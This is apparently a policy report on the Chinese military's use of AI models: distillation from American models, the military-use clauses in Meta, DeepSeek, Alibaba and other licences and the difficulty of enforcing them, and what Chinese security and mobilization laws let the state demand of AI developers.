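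Training on a teacher model's outputs may not transfer any of its safeguards to the student. If the outputs are answers to ordinary questions, they contain few or no examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request, so they do little to teach the student to refuse. Anthropic raised this concern with Reuters. It matters less for a model that can only describe Java than for a general assistant.

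Cheung is most concerned about reasoning. A student model trained only on the answer "three hours" learns just that answer, whereas one also trained on the working, in which the convoy's 120 kilometres are divided by its speed of 40 kilometres an hour, learns a method it might reuse. The Xidian researchers and their police colleagues collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Their paper supports Cheung's claim that researchers want the reasoning steps, but it also shows that some of the improvement came from human work.

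Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists were "systematically" capturing Western models' reasoning for surveillance, cyberwarfare and tactical decisions. The published cases are too few and too different from one another to establish that. Unit 96941's model was trained to describe software, which involves little of the kind of reasoning Cheung means.

### Claude and social media posts

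Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap Anthropic model from 2024, to write training examples for a text classifier. A classifier sorts text into categories, such as permitted and forbidden posts, and needs many labelled examples of each. Having Claude write them saves the work of finding and labelling real ones.

The researchers proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. Reuters groups the case with military and security-linked institutions because the university has ties to weapons makers, but content moderation is mainly a job for censors, police and internet companies. Cheung presents it as a danger to human rights, which is a better description than military use. Neither account reports that anyone has deployed the classifier.

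Several of Cheung's endnotes appear to be in the wrong order, which makes the study harder to find. The note for the North University case cites a paper on attacks against military command systems. The correct source is probably a 2025 paper by Yin Zhaoyu and two colleagues on classifying text with few examples and limited hardware.

### Distillation without an American teacher

Reuters names no American model in two of the most military-sounding cases it reviewed, so they may not have used OpenAI or Anthropic systems. In a 2024 paper, NUDT researchers used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting after losing contact with its operators. In 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Science shrank a target-recognition model to run on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned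 submarines.

In work like this, the teacher is usually a larger model that the researchers already have. Owning the teacher also gives them better training material than a closed model's customers get. Shown a picture of a ship, the teacher might assign a 70 percent chance to a destroyer, 25 percent to a frigate and 5 percent to a merchant vessel. The student can learn from all three numbers, including that destroyers look more like frigates than like merchant ships. No foreign company could prevent this by refusing service, and it is not evidence of copying American models.

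The PLA has begun to worry about others copying its models. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University published a paper on "data-free distillation", which reproduces a model's abilities without access to its parameters. They proposed ways to mask the information that a model's public answers reveal.

### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

Almost all AI companies use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and the practice is uncontroversial when the other model's owner agrees. The dispute is over companies that use outputs without permission to train competing models. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China or to firms under Beijing's control, and that it monitors for violations. OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond.

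Beijing had already rejected the accusations, accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism" and saying that American firms had done similar things. Analysts at Fudan University describe the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about Chinese open-source models. Some Americans also see a double standard. According to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out that Anthropic had trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission.

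The accusations against Chinese companies matter here because the PLA wants those companies' models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American policy group, collects Anthropic's counts of the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to four firms:

- Alibaba: more than 28.8 million
- MiniMax: more than 13 million
- Moonshot: more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: more than 150,000

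SCSP stresses that these are a provider's allegations and that no independent party has verified the counts. DeepSeek, the name that appears most often in PLA purchasing notices, accounts for about a third of one percent of the total. Its share could still be useful, since Vicuna's developers managed with a smaller number, but it could be only a small part of what went into DeepSeek's models.

The American government went further in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. The agencies accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had denied in July that it built K3 by distillation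 and credited its own innovations.

Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and connect it to R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before most of the American models on the agencies' list existed. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only in August and September 2025. Their outputs might have gone into later updates, but they cannot have contributed to the original R1. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away.

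Cheung cites a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Qwen-Max, when asked adversarial questions, identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest that the models were trained on the outputs of Anthropic and OpenAI systems, but models also pick up such phrases from chatbot transcripts on the internet. SCSP is similarly cautious, attributing the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models partly to real Chinese engineering. Benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of that engineering from the effect of training on American models' outputs.

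Han Shuo of Xiangtan University, whose paper Cheung summarises, considers bans on distillation by developers of closed models practically unenforceable, because copyright protects expression and distillation copies a model's capabilities. Han wants Beijing to let Chinese companies distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. Such a law could protect a Chinese company in Chinese courts, but it could not force Anthropic to give that company access to its models.

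### Domestic models with foreign teachers

The PLA's May 2026 notice for software development asked for models from the same four companies that Anthropic accuses. If even part of the accusation is true, a PLA unit that runs only Chinese models on Chinese chips can still benefit from the work of American companies that refuse to serve it. A contributor to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that extracted abilities could reach the Chinese military through military-civil fusion. If the models are open-weight, those abilities could reach the military even without that policy.

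Rahim Amir argues in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* that export controls can restrict chips but not the text a model writes. His argument is most convincing for small, specialised models like Unit 96941's, which need almost no computing power. A company building a rival to Claude still needs many chips, however much it trains on Claude's answers.

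Blocking access to a teacher model still limits what a student model can learn. The student stops improving when the supply of answers stops, and a laboratory that wants a newer teacher's abilities has to collect new answers. Unit 96941's model learned, at best, from the 2023 version of GPT-3.5. By the time the unit's paper appeared in 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba were offering better teacher models for free.

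## Licence terms on military use at Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Meta has forbidden military use of Llama since the first version, but in November 2024 it made an exception for the United States and some allies. DeepSeek also banned military use until January 2025, when it released R1 without the ban. Alibaba's main Qwen licences have no clause on military use.

### Meta's ban and its American exception

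Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which came with the first Llama in February 2023, allowed only non-commercial research. It prohibited use for "military purposes" and for surveillance, including research on surveillance. The prohibition also covered modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned ones, and any data the software produced, including answers used to train another model. The licence also excluded anyone on a government list of restricted parties.

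At first Meta granted access to the weights case by case to academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society, according to a company statement quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Within about a week someone leaked the weights online, and anyone could then get a copy without Meta's approval.

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it allowed commercial use and moved its list of banned uses into a separate policy, which the licence makes binding. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". Its examples include military work, warfare, espionage and anything covered by American arms-export rules. This wording is less clear than the first licence. An intelligence office could argue that a chatbot answering questions about foreign laboratories endangers nobody, though Meta could reply that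 the policy names both military use and espionage. The policy has no general ban on surveillance, so a police force like Yueqing's would have had more freedom with Llama 2 than with the original Llama.

Meta doesn't seem to have trained Llama 2 to refuse military work. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares the model's acceptable use policy with the risks that Meta's technical report says its safety training targeted. The two match closely on crime, hateful activity and unqualified professional advice, but the report's examples do not include military uses. Llama 2 would probably have answered an ordinary question about radar or tactics, whoever asked it.

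Meta's first LLaMA licence covered ChatBIT's base model, LLaMA-13B. The licence allowed non-commercial research, and the study was apparently non-commercial, but developing a tool for military intelligence broke the licence's ban on military purposes.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was unauthorised and contrary to the acceptable use policy. That policy was introduced with Llama 2, so Montgomery was probably citing the wrong document, though the correct one supported the same conclusion. The statement was also broader than either document, because both restrict how people use the model and neither names the PLA. It is arguable, for example, whether a military hospital that used Llama 2 to summarise patient records would break the policy.

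As written, the ban also applied to the Pentagon. A few days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. One of them, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama for military purposes, to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta gave similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

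Meta is unlikely to have arranged 14 partnerships in a few days, so it probably planned the announcement before the ChatBIT story appeared, though the timing makes it look like a reply. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the decision as a way for American models to become the world's standard before Chinese ones could.

The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, keeps Meta's clause banning military use, with added references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons. American agencies presumably rely on separate permission from Meta. The company therefore now objects only to military use by those it hasn't approved.

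### DeepSeek dropped its ban

The model licence that DeepSeek (2023) adopted that October was stricter than Meta's policy for Llama 2. An attachment lists forbidden uses, the second of which is "military use in any way". This ban applies whether or not a use risks injury, so it would cover paperwork at a military hospital as well as targeting.

The licence also required anyone who distributed a modified version to include the same restrictions in their own terms, as an enforceable provision, and to tell later users about them. DeepSeek counted models trained on its models' outputs as modified versions. A contractor that used such a model to train a small one for a drone would therefore have broken the licence, even if the drone carried none of DeepSeek's weights.

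DeepSeek used this licence for V2 and the original V3, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out in the discussion *DeepSeek-R1*. The licence may also have covered the model that the Chinese supplier TRS adopted in April 2024. If so, and if TRS put that model into the intelligence product that PLA universities appear to use, TRS either had special permission from DeepSeek or breached the licence.

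In January 2025, DeepSeek announced R1 with a "License Update" that put the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not list any forbidden uses. DeepSeek said the purpose was "clear open access" and invited users to distil the model and build businesses on it. The announcement did not mention the military.

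DeepSeek's desire to attract civilian developers is enough to explain the change. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, an open-source licence must let users decide how and where to use the technology. A ban on military use fails that test, as does a ban on commercial use. DeepSeek wanted to call R1 "fully open-source", so it had to remove the whole list of restrictions, including those on harming children and spreading false information. Nothing in the announcement suggests that DeepSeek was thinking of the PLA.

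The change still mattered for military users, because a PLA unit that installed R1 broke none of DeepSeek's terms, while one that installed the original V3 remained subject to the ban on military use. The OSAI Index (2025), which rates how open AI models are, lists the separate model licence for V3's base version and notes that DeepSeek claims to license R1, which it built on that version, under MIT alone. DeepSeek could license R1 this way because it owned both models. Notices that ask only for "DeepSeek" don't show which terms applied.

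DeepSeek could not, however, waive Meta's terms, which also cover models built on Llama. A PLA laboratory that installed the Llama-based "DeepSeek-70B" would therefore have broken Meta's ban on military use, even though the model looked Chinese.

### Alibaba's licences and the new conditions of 2026

Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023), the first Qwen licence, restricts competitors more than military users. It requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence, and it prohibits anyone from using Qwen to improve a rival language model. It also mentions export controls and requires users to obey applicable laws, but a Chinese military unit would probably not break Chinese law by using Qwen.

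Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which covered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, kept the user threshold and replaced the ban on using Qwen to improve rival models with a requirement to display "Built with Qwen" or a similar notice. It has no military clause either. Alibaba released most of the smaller models, which laboratories tend to choose for fine-tuning, under Apache 2.0, another standard open-source licence, which does not restrict what the software is used for.

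In 2026 several Chinese developers made their licence terms stricter, mostly to stop other companies from making money by hosting their models. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for K2 required only that very large businesses display the model's name (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). For K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot also requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model is still under Apache 2.0, but the much larger Max version has a revenue threshold of $50 million for similar businesses, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

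Another new licence, the Qwen Community License, covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Companies need permission if they sell access to models or offer AI assistants for coding and office work. Like Moonshot, Qwen exempts internal use, meaning use that gives no outsider access to the model or its outputs. A PLA unit running either model on its own closed network would normally qualify, so the new conditions would not affect it.

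MiniMax is the exception, because the licence for its M2.7 model requires written permission for commercial use and has an appendix that forbids users to "support any military purpose" (MiniMax, 2026). A Chinese company can therefore still ban military use, at least on paper. If the PLA buyers who asked for MiniMax models in May 2026 meant M2.7, the licence forbids the use they wanted, unless MiniMax agreed to it.

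| Developer and model | Date | Military use | Main commercial condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, first Llama | February 2023 | Forbidden | No commercial use |
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | Forbidden, with later exceptions for the US and allies | Separate licence above 700 million users |
| Alibaba Cloud, first Qwen | August 2023 | No clause | Separate licence above 100 million users |
| DeepSeek, V2 and original V3 | October 2023 | Forbidden | None |
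| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | No clause | Separate licence above 100 million users |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | No clause | None |
| MiniMax, M2.7 | 2026 | Forbidden | Written permission for any commercial use |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No clause | Separate agreement for large hosting businesses |
| Qwen, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2026 | No clause | Separate licence for hosting and work assistants |

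### Enforcing a ban against an army

To enforce a military ban, a developer has to learn of the breach, identify the user, find a court with power over that user and obtain an effective remedy. In the ChatBIT case, Meta learned of the breach only because the researchers had published their work. DeepSeek's old licence reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but the company cannot remotely control a copy of the model on an isolated military network.

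Knowing who wrote the paper does not settle who was bound by the licence, because any of ChatBIT's six authors might have obtained the weights, and they may have used a leaked copy. Under the first Llama licence, a person agrees to the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software. Anyone who accepts for an employer promises that they have the authority to do so, but a researcher probably can't bind the PLA by clicking a button. Meta required people downloading Llama 2 from Hugging Face to share their contact information, which helps only if the details are true and the person who downloads the file is the one who uses it.

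If there was no valid contract, Meta could sue for copyright infringement instead, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. Copyright traditionally protects what people create, and training software sets the weights automatically.

The first Llama licence sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California. American law generally protects foreign states, including their armed forces, from being sued in American courts, with exceptions for commercial activity and for states that give up the protection. Meta could argue that the PLA gave it up by accepting a licence that names a Californian court, but that depends on the PLA having accepted the licence with a click, which is doubtful. AVIC and Norinco would be somewhat easier to sue because they are companies, but Meta would still need to find property of theirs that an American court could seize. A Chinese court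 would be very unlikely to enforce an American judgment against either company or the army.

Even a court judgment that the PLA respected might achieve little. The first Llama licence ends automatically when a user breaks it, but the model keeps working. A court could order the user to delete every copy, but Meta could not inspect a Chinese military network to check. Damages would be hard to calculate because Llama was free and Meta had lost no sale.

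A Chinese developer would have some advantages in enforcing its licence. DeepSeek's old licence and Alibaba's Qwen licences specify Chinese law and courts in Hangzhou, where both companies are based, so neither company would have to overcome a foreign state's immunity. Chinese courts have also enforced open-source licences in disputes between companies. The most practical defendant would be the integrator that installed the model. Its name may appear in an award notice, it has money to lose, and DeepSeek's old licence required it to make its customers respect the ban on military use.

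But a Chinese developer seems very unlikely to sue to enforce its licence against a military project, let alone win. Suing would risk its relations with the government, which has legal powers to demand its cooperation. The Chinese Communist Party also controls both the courts and the army, so a judge would have little reason to obstruct a military project over a software licence.

The licence texts would also make enforcement difficult. DeepSeek's old licence bans military use but does not require a user in breach to delete the model. Alibaba's 2023 and 2024 Qwen licences require deletion if the company ends the agreement over a breach, but military use is not a breach. If DeepSeek or Alibaba objected to military use of R1 or an Apache-licensed Qwen model, it would have no term to enforce. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 has a usable clause on military use but names no court.

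### Whom the terms do bind

Critics can therefore call these bans ineffective, at least against the PLA. Pomfret and Pang wrote more cautiously in 2024 that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms because its models are public. Research at AVIC and Norinco supports the critics. Both groups used Llama 2 for work that its policy explicitly prohibits, and they published the results under their own names, apparently without fear of the consequences.

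Licences bind companies that have to worry about lawsuits and customers, though they were never likely to stop an enemy army. Lockheed Martin could not safely build Llama into military products while Meta's policy forbade it. Amazon and Microsoft, which host Llama for governments, would risk a lawsuit in their own country if they knowingly ran it for a forbidden user. A defence ministry in Britain or Australia would also want clear permission before it paid a contractor to use the model. Meta's public announcement in November 2024 makes most sense if these companies and governments took the terms seriously.

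This reply is correct, but it does not help anyone who wants to keep models from the PLA. In June 2024 Chinese military researchers published a tool built on Llama, while American contractors who followed Meta's licence terms still had to wait for permission. The ban on military use hindered the American military more than the Chinese one, and Meta lifted it for the Americans, who had been obeying it.

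The licence terms could have some effect on Chinese companies with business abroad. A Chinese cloud provider with American customers has contracts and a reputation to protect, so it might hesitate to host a model for a defence laboratory if the licence forbids military use. The specialised integrators that supply the PLA have less to lose, and most can avoid such terms by choosing R1 or an Apache-licensed Qwen.

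### Meta's retreat from open weights and partial return

Since then, Meta has relied more on withholding its best models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta hoped to release later versions openly.

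Meta began releasing open models again that summer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) covered a small one in August. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a much larger model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The two computers, which a military laboratory could easily afford, have about a terabyte of memory between them, so each weight would have to be stored in 8 bits or fewer.

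*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that the model's weights are on Hugging Face and three American cloud services. Meta says the model had additional safety training because its weights are open, but users can undo such training. The new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing. The announcement doesn't mention military use. If the licence restricts it, Meta would face the same difficulties in enforcing the restriction as it did with Llama.

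*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. The PLA cannot download it, whatever any licence permits, but anyone who wanted Muse Spark Open had to wait only about six months after the first closed Muse Spark.

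## What Chinese law lets the state demand of an AI developer

A PLA unit can run a published model without any help from the company that made it. The law matters when the military wants more, such as the company's engineers or an unreleased model. None of China's main security laws plainly requires a private company to build or adapt a model for the military in peacetime, but some provisions come close, and the state's powers grow considerably once it orders a mobilization.

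The provisions differ in who can use them and for what:

| Law and article | Who can use it | What they can ask for | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, 30 | Police and state security agencies | Technical help with national security work and criminal cases | Fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
| Data Security Law, 35 | Police and state security agencies | Data for the same purposes | Fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
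| National Intelligence Law, 7 and 14 | Civilian, police and military intelligence agencies | Help with intelligence work | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
| National Security Law, 77 | State security agencies, police and military bodies | Necessary support | Unspecified legal liability |
| National Defense Law, 56 | Armed forces | Help with training, readiness and operations | Unspecified legal liability |
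| National Defense Mobilization Law | Governments and military authorities, mainly after a mobilization order | Set tasks, supplies and property | Compulsion and fines in the 2010 version |

### Helping the police and state security agencies

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when those agencies are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Network operators include anyone who provides services over a network, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the law as amended in October 2025. A developer with a public chatbot would therefore qualify. The amendments commit the state to supporting AI research and computing power but add no duty to help the military.

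CSET's translation omits the article that penalises a refusal. A machine translation on NIAID ClinRegs, a US government database of rules for medical research, includes it. Under it, the authorities first order the company to comply, then fine it if it still refuses or if the case is serious. The managers responsible can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, similarly requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security agencies collect data. The agencies must first go through an approval procedure. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it probably covers a file of model weights.

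Both duties can be intrusive. An investigator could demand a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, or ask an engineer to trace the account that produced a piece of text. But the duties exist to help the police and state security agencies, and neither article gives the army any rights. Several months of training a model for a drone unit would also be hard to describe as "technical support" for an investigation.

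### What a company owes the armed forces

The army's best argument for demanding a developer's help in peacetime comes from the National Defense Law. Article 56, as translated in China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*, requires citizens and organisations to provide "convenience or other assistance" for military training, readiness duties and operations. A commander could argue that adapting a language model for an exercise is assistance with training. Article 11 makes anyone who refuses a defence obligation legally responsible but specifies no fine or procedure.

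The rest of the law suggests that the state should buy what the military needs rather than order companies to supply it. Article 56 does not mention research or production, which have their own chapter. Under that chapter, the state sets up a procurement system, promotes fair competition and offers preferential policies to suppliers, which it would have little reason to do if it could force them to take orders. Companies that take military orders must keep secrets, deliver on time and meet quality standards, but the law does not state that a company must accept an order.

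An older law is vaguer and, on paper, broader. Article 77 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), translated by DigiChina, requires organisations to give necessary support to state security agencies, the police and relevant military bodies. The article explicitly covers the military and is not limited to intelligence or training. It does not define what "necessary support" might involve for a software company or specify who decides.

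The state's strongest powers depend on mobilization, which turns a country's economy and society to defence. The legislature adopted a revised National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October (China Daily, *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026). It was the first major revision since 2010, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

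Article 9 of the April draft of the revised National Defense Mobilization Law, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), requires organisations to complete preparations in peacetime and to carry out set tasks once the state decides to mobilize. The Indian think tank CPPR reports that Article 10 of the final law contains the same duties. The revision also clarifies duties to take part in surveys of mobilization potential, so for an AI developer, preparation could mean answering an official survey about its chips and engineers.

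A PLA unit cannot start the second stage by itself. Under the National Defense Law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilization and the president issues the order. But the grounds for mobilization are broad and include threats to China's "development interests". The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, thinks the revised wording could let Beijing use the law in a crisis short of war.

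Once mobilization begins, the state can requisition equipment and premises. The revised law adds expropriation, which implies fuller control than temporary use. Companies may have to switch to defence production and build spare capacity, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing is preparing a legal framework for mobilizing resources*. A government could plausibly use such powers to make an AI company train a military model.

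In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman points out that the draft extended duties on stockpiling and priority supply to data and software. Hoffman concludes that the legal system treats a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilize, which fairly describes what could happen after an order. Hoffman also writes that converting civilian AI to military use is already required, but the duty to make "preparations" supports that claim less well.

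Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) claims that Article 7, which sets up a data service system for mobilization, removes any meaningful legal barrier between Chinese companies' data and the military. In the April draft, the article was one sentence that committed the state to building such a system and did not order companies to do anything. The final version may go further, since Datenna quotes a phrase that is not in the draft. But Datenna also sells checks on Chinese businesses, and its brief ends by offering a demonstration.

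Datenna lists telecommunications, network security and defence research among the sectors with defence service duties under Article 60. It does not list AI development separately, although Article 8 brings AI into mobilization planning. A large cloud company would probably fall under telecommunications or network security. A small laboratory that only trains models might not fall under any of the listed sectors.

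The state's legal power to mobilize companies does not guarantee that they will meet its needs. Researchers at Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's drone industry could meet only 60 percent of wartime needs, even though China makes about 70 percent of the world's drones. Dong Fang Hong, a defence think tank in Beijing, attributes the shortfall mostly to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. Leading AI companies may be easier to mobilize because there are few of them, but an AI laboratory depends more than a drone factory does on the willing effort of a few specialists.

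### The dispute over the intelligence law

Western officials cite the National Intelligence Law most often. In the translated text of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary" support. These agencies include military intelligence, so part of the PLA can use this power.

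Many Western officials think these two articles give the state a general power of command. A Canadian member of parliament said in a committee hearing that the law compels all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to work with state agents on request (openparliament.ca). The American government's counterintelligence centre warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist intelligence efforts (NCSC, 2023). Soon after the law passed, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) called the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended.

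The law's wording and drafting history both support this reading. No type of organisation is exempt, the agency that wants help apparently decides what is necessary, and no judge has to approve the request. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a brief from a Swedish research centre, compares the final text with a May 2017 draft. The draft listed the bodies it covered, including companies and political parties, while the final law has only the word "organisations". Carlsson infers that the legislature wanted to cover every kind of organisation, including the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

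Some scholars of Chinese law read the Article 7 duty more narrowly, and their best argument rests on the surrounding articles. Article 16 lets intelligence officers enter restricted places, question people and examine files. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return and pay for. If Article 7 allowed agencies to demand anything, the legislature would not have needed to list these specific powers. Article 12 lets agencies form cooperative relationships and entrust work to others, which looks like the normal route for a large technical project. On this reading, "in accordance with the law" means that an agency can compel help only if a specific legal provision gives it that power.

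A third view is that the law's wording makes little difference. Carlsson argues that Chinese people and companies already had to help the state before 2017, because of basic power relations and custom, and that the law only confirmed the practice. The courts belong to the same party-state as the agencies, so a company has no independent court to hear its objection. The American legal scholar Jerome Cohen writes in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that the secret police are free to ignore any Chinese law when they think it desirable.

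The narrow reading fits the text better, at least for a demand to build something new. But it is a poor guide to what a company would do when an intelligence officer calls, and Carlsson and Cohen are more convincing on that question. Their view is also awkward for governments that treat Article 7 as proof against Chinese companies, because if the state's power matters more than the law's wording, repealing the article would make those companies no safer. A company's legal opinion that the article doesn't apply to it would also be worth very little.

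Even the broad reading does not cover most of the military projects in the public record. The law concerns intelligence work, so a hospital cannot use it to get help with medical records, and a unit cannot use it to get an assistant for writing software. ChatBIT is a harder case because it was meant for intelligence analysis and two of its authors work at the Academy of Military Science. The law does not name the agencies it covers, so it is unclear whether a research academy is one of them.

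### Pressure without a statute

The formal penalties are tiny for a large company. The maximum fine for refusing to hand over data is about $74,000 at the exchange rate in CSET's translation. In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, more than 36,000 times as much, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. That case was unrelated to the military, but it shows how heavily a civilian regulator can fine a company that has lost official favour, and executives deciding how to answer the PLA would know this.

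The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company where at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. In a private company, this organisation has no general right to decide what the business sells, but it gives officials a regular way to tell the company what they want. Managers who are Party members are subject to Party discipline as well as the law.

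Money probably matters more to young AI companies. The House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026 says leading Chinese developers run heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. An official who controls some of that support can hurt a developer through inaction, such as not renewing its cheap access to chips. The report's opening account shows that the companies depend on the state, but gives no example of an official using that dependence to obtain military work.

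Companies also have commercial reasons to seek military work. McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organisations bidding for the AI-related contracts in their collection. The 2,090 contracts with a published value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. These sums are small, but winning a contract can lead to private work with better margins, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies and a better reputation. With so many willing bidders, the PLA rarely needs to force anyone to install or fine-tune an open model. It would have more reason to pressure a company for something only that company has.

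Regulators can delay a developer's civilian products. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow special rules, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to models that a company keeps for internal use, so they give officials leverage over the company's income but no direct control over its research.

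In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The likely purpose was to protect trade secrets and prevent foreign companies from recruiting the staff, not to make them work for the army. But engineers who can't leave the country have fewer ways to avoid a military project they object to.

Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to the House committee. If the restrictions stopped developers from publishing weights, the developers would regain the technical ability to withhold a model from the PLA. But they would lose foreign customers, and the fear of losing those customers is one of the few commercial reasons a Chinese company has to avoid military work.

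### Four requests to one developer

Suppose a private Chinese company with no defence contracts has published the weights of one model and kept a stronger one on its own servers. In peacetime, a PLA research institute outside military intelligence asks it for four things.

The institute first asks the company for permission to use the published model, whose weights it can download whatever the licence says. A standard open-source licence already gives that permission. If the licence forbids military use, no provision clearly requires the company to make an exception, although the institute could cite the general duties to assist the armed forces.

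Next, the institute wants the company to send engineers to adapt the model. A refusal would set the institute back, at least by delaying its work. If the adapted model is for military training or operations, the institute's best legal argument is Article 56 of the National Defense Law. The company could reply that the army has a procurement system for technical services and should use it. No rule settles how many engineers a company would have to send, for how long or at whose expense. If the company signs a contract, its obligations are much clearer, because it must then deliver on time and to the required standard.

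A military intelligence agency would have a better claim to the engineers' help under Article 14 of the intelligence law, particularly for a short job such as getting the model to run on the agency's computers. After a mobilization order, the state could also approach the engineers directly. CPPR reports that the revised mobilization law places duties on men aged 18 to 60, among others.

The third request is for a new version of the model, trained for military use. This would occupy the company's staff and chips for weeks or months, and of the requests it has the least legal support in peacetime. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law are about helping investigators. The National Defense Law regulates companies that accept military research or production but has no clear rule for one that declines. An intelligence agency could try Article 14, though a whole development project is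 hard to describe as "necessary support". The state would have a stronger legal basis during mobilization, when it can assign production tasks and put the company's equipment to defence use.

Finally, the institute asks for the weights of the unreleased model. This demand takes less work to meet than the last, since the company only has to copy a file, but the weights may be its most valuable asset. The institute has no clear right to them in peacetime. State security officers have a stronger case under the Data Security Law, if they can connect the weights to a national security matter and obtain approval. Military intelligence officers could cite their power to examine and collect files. None of these provisions mentions model weights, and all of them date from before Chinese companies had models that an army would badly want.

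During a mobilization, the state could probably take the unreleased model as software or as "other property". The requisition rules are better suited to trucks and buildings, which the army can return. Returning a copy of a model means little if the army may have kept another. The National Defense Law provides for compensation for direct economic losses, but the company might struggle to prove any, because it would still have its model and could keep selling access to it.

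## How DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu have responded to military use

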